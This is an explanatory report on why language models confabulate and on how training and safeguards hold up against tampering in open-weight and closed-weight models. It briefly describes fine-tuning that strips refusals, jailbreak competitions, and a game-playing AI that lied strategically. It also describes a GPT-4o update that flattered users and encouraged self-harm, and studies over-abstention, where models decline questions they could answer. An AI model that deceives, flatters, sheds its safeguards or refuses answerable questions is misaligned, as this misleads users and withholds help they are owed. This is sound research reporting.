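# Training trustworthy models: reducing confabulation and resisting tampering in open-weight and closed-weight systems

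## What are confabulation and tampering, and how do open and closed models differ?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next from the text so far. Such models are now used in chat assistants, search tools and coding software. Confabulation and tampering are two of the problems researchers face in making them reliable. Confabulation, which most papers call hallucination, is when a model states something plausible but false as fact. Tampering is when someone changes the model itself, on purpose or by accident, in a way that weakens its safeguards. A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful output, whether inside the model or around it.

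*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) gives "reducing confabulation, increasing robustness against tampering" as its examples of what training a trustworthy model involves. It applies this to both closed models, whose inner workings the developer keeps private, and open models, which anyone can download. The research agenda came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, work at AI companies, government safety institutes, universities and civil society groups.

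### How developers make a model

A model consists of layers of connected simple computing units. Each connection has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. A large model has billions of weights, which determine how it turns an input, called the prompt, into an output. The model contains no list of facts that an engineer could open and correct.

Suppose a user asks a model for a little-known chemist's birthday, and then for instructions for making a virus more dangerous. The developer wants a correct date or an admission of ignorance in response to the first request, and a refusal in response to the second.

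In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs an immense body of text, much of it from the internet, through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training text includes a great many sentences that give somebody's date of birth, so the model can produce another one fluently. If the chemist's own date appeared once or never, the model has probably not learned it. But textbooks and research papers in the training text may have taught the model a good deal of biology relevant to the virus.

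Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Human raters can score the answers, or a program can where automatic checking is possible, as in mathematics. A developer can use either method to teach the model to refuse the virus request and to answer "I don't know" about the chemist. But if a grader gives a point for a correct date and nothing for either a wrong date or "I don't know", the model scores higher on average by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make this incentive a central part of their explanation of confabulation in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

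Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. It needs far less computation than pretraining, and people other than the original developer often do it, for example to adapt a model to legal drafting or a minority language. Fine-tuning can train a model to refuse certain requests, and further fine-tuning can remove those refusals.

Users usually interact with a system, meaning one or more models plus other software. ChatGPT, for example, combines OpenAI's models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Some safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests about dangerous viruses, are part of the system and do not change the model's weights.

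### Confabulation, lying and copied errors

Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his co-authors asked a chatbot for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong, according to Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI*. When they asked several chatbots about his doctoral dissertation, they got several incorrect titles. Each answer would have looked plausible to someone who saw only that one.

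The alternative is abstention: the model gives no answer and admits that it does not know. Kalai's team points out in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* that confabulation is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. How uncertain it should be before it does so is a choice, and two further terms make that choice precise:

- Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that a calibrated model gives at 70% confidence, 70% are right. A model with no information about the chemist has about one chance in 365 of hitting the right day, so its confidence in any single date should be around 0.3%.
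- A confidence target is the probability of being right above which the model should answer and below which it should abstain. With a target of 75%, the model should decline to name the chemist's birthday.

Calibration alone does not prevent confabulation. A model could accurately estimate how likely it is to be right about a date and still state the date without saying how sure it is.

Unlike confabulation, lying requires a model to contradict its own internal information. Casper and Mindermann define dishonesty as asserting something contrary to what the system internally "believes", and distinguish it from incompetence, where the system has failed to form an accurate "belief" in the first place. They put "belief" in quotation marks and use it to mean information that researchers can sometimes read out of a model's internal computations, without claiming that models have beliefs as people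 do. If a model wrongly gives the chemist's birthday as 9 June, it is lying if those computations represent the date as 4 March and confabulating if they represent no date at all, but the user sees the same answer in both cases.

Casper and Mindermann report that leading models now hallucinate less, while researchers have documented separate incidents of strategic dishonesty. In one case that Bengio and colleagues describe, a game-playing AI excused its silence towards another player by claiming it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Teaching a model more facts, or teaching it to abstain, does little to prevent this kind of false statement, so a falling rate of factual error is weak evidence of honesty.

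A model can also repeat an error from a document. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant text from a database or the web and adds it to the prompt. If a fetched biography gives the wrong birthday and the model repeats it, the answer is false but matches the source, and the remedy is a better source. If the biography is right and the model gives a different date, the model has confabulated, and a reader who has the biography can catch the error.

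### Tampering and jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A user might keep rewording the virus request until one version works. The jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so the next user who asks plainly still gets a refusal. Open and closed models are both vulnerable. Casper and Mindermann cite a competition in which participants found over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial AI systems.

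Tampering alters the model. The person doing it changes the weights, usually by fine-tuning, or changes the activations, which are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a prompt. A copy with altered weights may answer the virus request however plainly somebody puts it, and its maker can pass it on. Intent is not necessary. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list benign fine-tuning alongside the adversarial kind among the changes that have brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe before. A company that trains a model further on its own harmless documents could therefore weaken the refusals without noticing. (Usage varies. In the glossary of the International AI Safety Report, "tampering" means secret interference while a system is under development, such as planting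 hidden code.)

Casper and colleagues write that people can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of how much effort, data and computation an attacker needs to defeat a safeguard while keeping the model useful.

Developers who want more resistance to tampering than refusal training provides have tried to limit what the model knows. Data filtering removes selected material, such as papers on dangerous viruses, from the training text before pretraining. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose specific knowledge.

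### Who controls a model after release

Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. The weights of a closed-weight model stay with the provider, and other people use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the provider's computers.

| | Closed-weight model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on prompts and answers | The provider runs them on every request | The downloader can keep them or switch them off |
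| Monitoring | The provider can check who its customers are, look for misuse and close accounts | Nobody can watch all the copies |
| Updates | The provider can change the model for all users | Each downloader decides whether to adopt a new version |
| Withdrawal | The provider can end access | Existing copies keep working |
| Changes to the weights | The provider makes them, and may offer customers limited fine-tuning | The downloader can make any change |

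Casper and colleagues illustrate the point about withdrawal with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. It restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could not have recalled those copies. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, still sees some use in halting downloads and offering a safer replacement, because both slow the spread of the original model.

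The same holds for confabulation. If the developer of a closed model finds a way to make it abstain more reliably, the developer can give every user the improved version. Old copies of an open model will confabulate as often as before until the people who run them install the new one. But those people don't have to wait for the developer, because they can fine-tune the model themselves or connect it to a database they trust.

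Models can also fall between fully open and fully closed. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, and researchers have used this service to weaken safeguards, so tampering is possible even when the weights are private. Most developers who publish weights do not release their training data or code, which is why Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to the more familiar "open source".

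### Benefits and risks of open weights

Few organisations can afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model, but published weights let others build on one. Bengio and colleagues mention developers who adapt models to languages that commercial products serve badly, and users who run a model on their own machines so that sensitive data never reaches another company's servers. The UK AI Security Institute adds that open weights bring transparency, wider testing for flaws and less market concentration. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. For example, telling a lie from a confabulation requires examining a model's internal computations, which outsiders can seldom do with a closed model.

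Some of the harms are already documented. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The potential harm grows as models become more capable. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, and several developers of closed models have said they can no longer rule out a high risk of misuse in biology or cyberattacks.

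People disagree about whether a particular release is worth its risk. One proposal is to judge it by marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. On this view, publishing a model hardly better than those already available does little harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that the added danger is hard to estimate, and that a series of small increases can add up to a large one that nobody decided to accept. However, Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that keeping the weights of some models closed might seriously hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

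### Why the two problems belong together

In both problems, post-training may change what a model says without changing what it knows. Here, a model "knows" information if it can reproduce or use it under some prompt, or after a little further training. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change afterwards. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups together refusing harmful requests, giving truthful information and declining tasks beyond the model's abilities. Developers train all three behaviours into models that may still have dangerous knowledge.

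In both the chemist and virus examples, the model learns a new behavior without necessarily changing what it knows. A model that has learned to answer "I don't know" about the chemist's birthday knows no more about the chemist than it did before, and one that has learned to refuse the virus request may know just as much virology. Further training can change these behaviors, so fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals might also make it less ready to admit ignorance.

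Despite these similarities, a user whose model confabulates usually wants the truth, whereas someone who deliberately tampers with a model is working against its safeguards. A method that works in the first case may fail in the second. The two aims can also conflict, because making a model more accurate across the board, including in subjects like virology, also makes it more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Casper and Mindermann leave the balance between factual, honest answers and the risk of supplying harmful information to future research.

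## Why do language models confabulate?

Kalai and colleagues trace confabulation to two stages in a model's development. After pretraining, a model tends to guess at a birthday it has not learned, because facts like birthdays follow no pattern it could use to infer them. Developers then compare models on tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The four researchers, three of whom have worked at OpenAI, released this account in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in May 2026.

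Models confabulate about much more than birthdays. In November 2025 the team asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. It can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but the models answered with "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of the responses contained an admission of ignorance or a request for more context.

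### Why pretraining leads to false statements

Some false statements come from the many errors in the training text. But Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model would state falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true.

Their proof applies to models that do reasonably well at pretraining's task, which is to give each possible piece of text a probability that matches how often such text occurs. This condition is needed because some models never err. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, and neither does one that only recites its training text, but neither program does the pretraining task well.

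Generating true statements is at least as hard as classifying statements as true or false. A model that reliably generates true statements must give them higher probabilities than false ones, and anyone could use those probabilities to classify statements. So if the training text doesn't contain enough information to classify the statements, the model will generate some false ones.

To make this exact, take a set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements, appearing as often as they do in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Count the model as accepting a statement if its probability of generating that statement is above 1/E. Then:

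err ≥ 2 × mis − V/E − δ

- err is the proportion of the model's own output that is false.
- mis is the proportion of test items that the model misclassifies.
- V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration: the difference between how often the training text contains statements above the 1/E cut-off and how often the model generates them.

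The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half of the test. There are E of them, so each one appears with probability 1/(2E). If the model wrongly accepts an error, it generates that error with probability above 1/E, at least twice as often as it appears in the test. If the model wrongly rejects valid statements, it gives each a probability of at most 1/E, so together they fill at most V/E of its output. But a calibrated model must generate statements below the cut-off about as often as the training text contains them, so false statements must account for the rest.

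If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the model rejects them all. It correctly rejects the wrong dates but also rejects the true one, which makes up half the test, so mis is 1/2. V/E is 1/364, and δ is zero because no date is above the cut-off. The bound gives an error rate of at least 99.7%, which matches the error rate of a model that picks one of the 365 dates at random.

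Spelling is different because correct and incorrect spellings follow patterns. A good model can tell them apart, so mis is close to zero and the bound allows an error rate close to zero. This fits the observation that models that invent dates seldom misspell words.

The bound is only informative if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make it small. Developers train a model to minimise cross-entropy, a score that rises when the model gives low probability to text that actually occurs. If the model generated statements above the cut-off too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would lower the score, so training pushes δ towards zero. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

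### Facts that appear only once

Applying the theory to a real body of text requires estimating how many facts the text leaves out. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next item in a sample will be new as the proportion of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If a large share of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, many other birthdays probably don't appear at all.

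Kalai and colleagues use this estimate for arbitrary facts, meaning facts with no pattern to learn. With at least 99% probability:

err ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by N. E is now the number of wrong answers to each question, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

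Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are each the only mention of someone's birthday. Then s is 20%. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5. If δ is negligible and people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, the model will state a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. With a million statements instead of 100 million, the third term would be nearly 12 points and the guaranteed minimum error rate would fall below 8%. Kalai and colleagues summarize the result as hallucination on at least 20% of birthdays when 20% appear once, which is an approximation for very large training sets.

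In the proof in Kalai and colleagues' supplement, the errors concern people whose birthdays the training text never states. The proof uses the people mentioned once only to estimate how many such people there are. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that remembers every birthday in its training text and picks at random for the rest. Its error rate is close to s, so nobody could prove a much higher bound under the same assumptions. Real models may also forget dates that appear only once in training, which would add to the errors.

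The same construction shows why adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not be enough. Suppose half the texts that mention an obscure person's birthday say it is unknown. A calibrated model would learn to abstain half the time and make up a date the other half.

In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the proportion of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which halved hallucination in some cases. Both results fit the theory, although a training set of about 5,000 examples is tiny compared with the text used to train a commercial model.

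The bound doesn't explain every error. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, and because capitals all appear many times, s is zero and the bound is uninformative. But books and articles also appear repeatedly, on authors' web pages and in other people's references, and models have often invented titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

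Counting letters is a similar case. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds, when it has one. Models process text in chunks called tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, so they don't handle the letters one by one. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Later training can also add errors, for instance when someone fine-tunes a model on facts that are new to it. So a model may confabulate often even if few of the facts in its training data appear only once.

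### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Post-training partly teaches models not to guess. Kalai and colleagues think it falls short because of how developers measure progress. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. A model that guesses a person's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, therefore scores higher on average than one that admits it doesn't know.

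The team examined ten influential benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair answer with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a model may still score higher by making something up. Many other benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes mark long wrong answers as right.

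SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much accuracy alone can hide. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

On accuracy, o4-mini wins by 4.6 points, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

Subtracting points for wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its average score from answering is p − (1 − p) × L, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only when p is above a confidence target t, the test designer sets L to t/(1 − t).

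For a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, which is a slip.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. The best choice for the same 60% chance depends on the penalty:

| Confidence target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score from answering at p = 0.6 | Better choice |
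|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

A designer can get the same effect by giving one point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a model with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.75 points by abstaining but averages only 0.6 by guessing.

With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini's SimpleQA results above give a score of −4.8 points per 100 questions, and o4-mini's give −56.2. GPT-5-mini had looked slightly worse than o4-mini but now scores much higher.

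### Tests that state their penalties

Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers have also used such penalties to measure hallucination, but usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose including the grading rules for wrong answers and abstentions in each question, which they call an open rubric. For example, a question might include a note that a wrong answer loses 3 points and that the model should abstain unless it is more than 75% likely to be right.

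*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that test questions should state the penalty for a wrong answer, partly to make comparisons between models fairer. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains will do well when it is high, a model that often guesses will do well when it is low, and developers can keep arguing about which penalty is right. If the question states the penalty, the same model can do best at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains, which OpenAI calls behavioural calibration. Evaluators can check for this by comparing accuracy and error rates at different penalties, without asking the model to put a number on its confidence.

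Kalai and colleagues also want to change existing benchmarks instead of adding new ones for hallucination. Doing well on one hallucination test gives a developer little reason to accept a drop of several places on the popular leaderboards. SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs, currently gives a wrong fix the same score as an admission that the model couldn't find one.

In February 2026 the team tested whether open rubrics would favour a simple remedy for hallucination. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, and the same model then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The table gives average scores without the check and then with it:

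| | No rubric, accuracy only | Stated penalty of 0 | Stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model but lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who cared about accuracy would leave it out. When the rubric was stated, the check improved the score in every case. Even without the check, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose 9 points when it was instructed to guess, which suggests it had not been giving answers that would often have been correct.

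Abstaining is pointless at a penalty of 0, so the researchers changed the check there to pick the better of the two answers. The small gains at that penalty come from this different procedure, which makes the comparison less clean. The original check also improved scores under a penalty of 1 when the question didn't mention the penalty, so much of the benefit comes from having a penalty at all. Stating the rubric lets a model guess when the test rewards guessing and abstain when it doesn't. The models were not yet very good at this. Without the check, all four scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, and would have done better by never answering.

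### What happens inside a model

The statistical theory doesn't describe the computations that lead a particular model to answer or abstain. Some researchers have looked for these computations in a model's activations. There they can identify patterns, called features, that correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a familiar name.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, that distinguish names the model recognizes from names it doesn't. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version refuse almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar people and things, as well as one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made refusals slightly rarer and could produce an invented answer. Both features were present in the base model, before any chat training, so post-training apparently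 taught the model to abstain by using a distinction it had learned in pretraining.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. The researchers first gave the model an unfinished sentence about the sport Michael Batkin plays, without the formatting that marks a chat. It completed the sentence with "pickleball", the kind of guess the theory predicts from pretraining. When they asked the question in a chat, it replied that it could find no record of him.

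In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. If the question is about someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress that default and the model answers. Batkin's name doesn't trigger them, so the model declines. The researchers confirmed this by switching on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, which made the model claim that he plays chess.

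This can also go wrong without any intervention, when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact that the user wants. Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the default refusal, so the model gave a title that suited his field. When the researchers turned those features down far enough, it declined to answer. If this mechanism is common, models may be more likely to confabulate about moderately well-known people than about complete unknowns.

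Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Turning on the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The researchers used questions with no available answer, such as questions about a passage that lacks the necessary information. Just before a model produced its first word, they measured how strongly it favoured words that begin an answer over words that begin an abstention. This margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. It was generally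 lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had picked up some sign that they couldn't answer. They still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Components that favoured answering acted in the earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the later group a thousandfold barely reduced the unsupported answers. But a small separate program, trained on the activations of these components, was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models at deciding when to abstain. So at least some confabulation happens even though the model has usable information that it should abstain.

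This differs from the finding in Claude, where abstention is the default and recognising a name suppresses it. The two studies used different models, methods and kinds of question, so both findings may be correct. A question nobody could answer is also different from one whose answer the model never learned.

### Objections to the theory

Some objections to the bound for once-seen facts concern its assumption that every correct answer is a random draw, independent of all the others and with only one way to write it. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption, but a dissertation title depends on the author's field and period, so a model can do better than a random guess. Kalai and colleagues reply that several of their simplifications make the bound too low. Real training text contains errors, and most facts can be stated in many ways, so real models should err more. That is plausible for those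 two simplifications, but it doesn't address the objection about partly predictable facts.

The size of the training text matters too. *Innovation* (2026) examines a bound that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024. That bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough relative to the number of facts missing from it. Kalai and Vempala added an assumption about how evenly probability is spread over the missing facts, to avoid the conclusion that collecting more text would solve the problem. In the newer version, more text helps to the extent that it reduces the share of facts seen only once, but some birthdays will always be unpublished.

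A more basic objection is that a model can avoid all these errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues agree, and write in their OpenAI preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. They give the example of a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it doesn't violate the theorem, because its output looks nothing like ordinary text and δ is therefore large.

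Calibration here, as measured by δ, means that a model generates certain statements as often as its training text contains them. A chatbot that always abstains when unsure fails this measure, but it could still be calibrated in the everyday sense that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. So a finished assistant can avoid false statements and still be honest about its confidence. The bound explains where the tendency to guess comes from, but it doesn't rule out training that tendency away.

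Even a model with better knowledge would sometimes need to abstain. OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. Web search fills some gaps in a model's knowledge, but when a search finds nothing, a test that counts only right answers still rewards guessing.

It is less certain that changing the tests would change the models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimise for benchmark scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. Their experiment shows that open rubrics would give a better score to a model with the consistency check. They didn't train any models, so the experiment can't show whether developers would respond or how much hallucination would fall.

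Their SimpleQA results also show that a developer can accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer errors. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the questions even though wrong answers carried no penalty, and OpenAI still released it. The team acknowledges that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, although most major benchmarks rewarded guessing during those years. The incentive to guess may slow progress, but it hasn't prevented it.

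Ordinary users rarely state a confidence target, as Kalai and colleagues recognise. A model could learn to abstain when a test mentions penalties but keep guessing when a user asks a question. A test without stated penalties is closer to everyday use, and it could also measure whether a model, without being told, treats a mistake about a lift's weight limit as more serious than one about an acronym. Dividing responses into right, wrong and abstaining also has no category for a useful hedge such as "probably in the 1920s".

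Developers can add the same penalties to their reinforcement learning rewards, which affect the model directly, without waiting for the leaderboards to change.

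## Can training teach a model to say that it does not know?

Training can make a model abstain on many of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, but it can also make the model abstain on questions it would have answered correctly. A fall in errors therefore means little without a count of the correct answers lost. Researchers have mostly tested the methods in this section on open-weight models with about 2 to 30 billion weights, which are small compared with commercial assistants.

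### Training on examples of "I don't know"

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. In R-Tuning (2024), researchers first check which training questions a model can already answer. They train it to give the correct answers to those questions and label the rest "I don't know". *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the model tries each question 256 times, and a question counts as unknown only if every attempt fails. Each model needs its own training set, because one model may know answers that another doesn't.

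R-Tuning works fairly well on questions like those in its training set. On new subjects, it tends to make a model decline questions it could have answered (over-abstention). An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, applied R-Tuning to Llama3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, using fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. The share of correct answers fell from 49% to 41% on similar test questions, from 68% to 26% on general-knowledge questions, and from 65% to 15% on science exam questions. An and Xu blame the coarse training signal, which sorts whole questions into known and unknown regardless of how confident the model is in a particular answer.

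### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning lets a developer penalize errors. Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is p − (1 − p), which is above zero only if p is greater than 0.5. TruthRL therefore trains a model to abstain when its confidence is below 50%.

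The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose half of a model's answers to the chemist question are wrong dates and half are abstentions. A reward that gives −1 to everything except a correct answer scores both the same, so training can't favour either. Under TruthRL, the abstentions score above the group's average, so they become more common. If half of the answers are correct dates and half are abstentions, the abstentions score below average and become rarer. The same reward can therefore encourage abstention on some questions and discourage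 it on others, without anyone labelling the questions in advance.

Wei and colleagues tested two open-weight models on four sets of factual questions. These are the average percentages when the models had no documents to consult:

| | Llama3.1-8B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
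| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, no credit for abstaining | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

Reinforcement learning that gave no credit for abstaining produced more right answers and more wrong ones, and almost eliminated abstention. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives, because the two reinforcement-learning rows differ only in the reward. With TruthRL, Llama made fewer than half as many errors and kept nearly all its right answers, but Qwen lost about a fifth of its right answers.

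The score is right answers minus wrong answers, so a model that never answers scores zero. Both models scored below zero after R-Tuning (−13.6 and −1.5) and above zero after TruthRL (10.5 and 5.7). On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, both TruthRL models still scored below zero. TruthRL also reduced errors when the models were given retrieved documents.

Three-valued rewards don't always teach a model when to abstain. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, c points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering earns more on average when the probability of being right, p, is greater than c. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with c set to 0.4, and it ended up abstaining on every training problem. A small network that had to solve a maze or retreat to a safe square behaved similarly.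 It always retreated when c was 0.3 or more, and almost never did when c was 0.1.

A model that is still weak at a task does better by abstaining, so training pushes it to abstain before it has had time to improve. Once nearly all of its sampled answers are abstentions, the algorithm has few attempts to compare them with. Arora and colleagues prove that the update shrinks in proportion to the remaining probability of other outcomes, so the model gets stuck abstaining.

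Their remedy, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log(probability of a right answer) + c × log(1 − probability of a wrong answer)

A logarithm falls steeply as its argument approaches zero, so training still strongly encourages a model that has almost stopped giving right answers to attempt them. With this change, the 1.7-billion-weight model answered 21% of questions correctly and abstained on 58% by the end of training. A 4-billion-weight version was tested on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time when prompted always to attempt an answer and 8.9% of the time when prompted to be careful. The careful prompt reduced its right answers by only 3.1 percentage points.

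The remedy keeps the model out of the trap, but it also rewards some guessing. If the model's chance p of solving a problem is below c, it scores highest by attempting the problem a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time, instead of never. With c at 0.8 and p at 0.1, that is 22% of the time.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also give its confidence along with an answer, so that the user or a program can decide whether to rely on it. An and Xu use two labels, "sure" and "unsure", and treat "unsure" as an abstention. During training the model answers each question ten times, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. An answer earns the confidence reward if it is labelled "sure" and belongs to a group of at least five, or is labelled "unsure" and belongs to a smaller group. If seven of the ten answers give the chemist's birthday as 4 March, those seven earn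 the reward if they are labelled "sure", and the other three earn it if they are labelled "unsure".

This semantic confidence reward scores each answer separately and avoided much of R-Tuning's over-abstention. Llama3-8B still answered 62% of the general-knowledge questions and 52% of the science questions correctly, compared with 26% and 15% after R-Tuning. On a combined measure of answering known questions and abstaining on unknown ones, R-Tuning scored higher on questions like those in training, but An and Xu's method did better on all three new sets. A model that gives the same wrong date ten times would still earn the full confidence reward, so An and Xu add a separate reward for correct answers.

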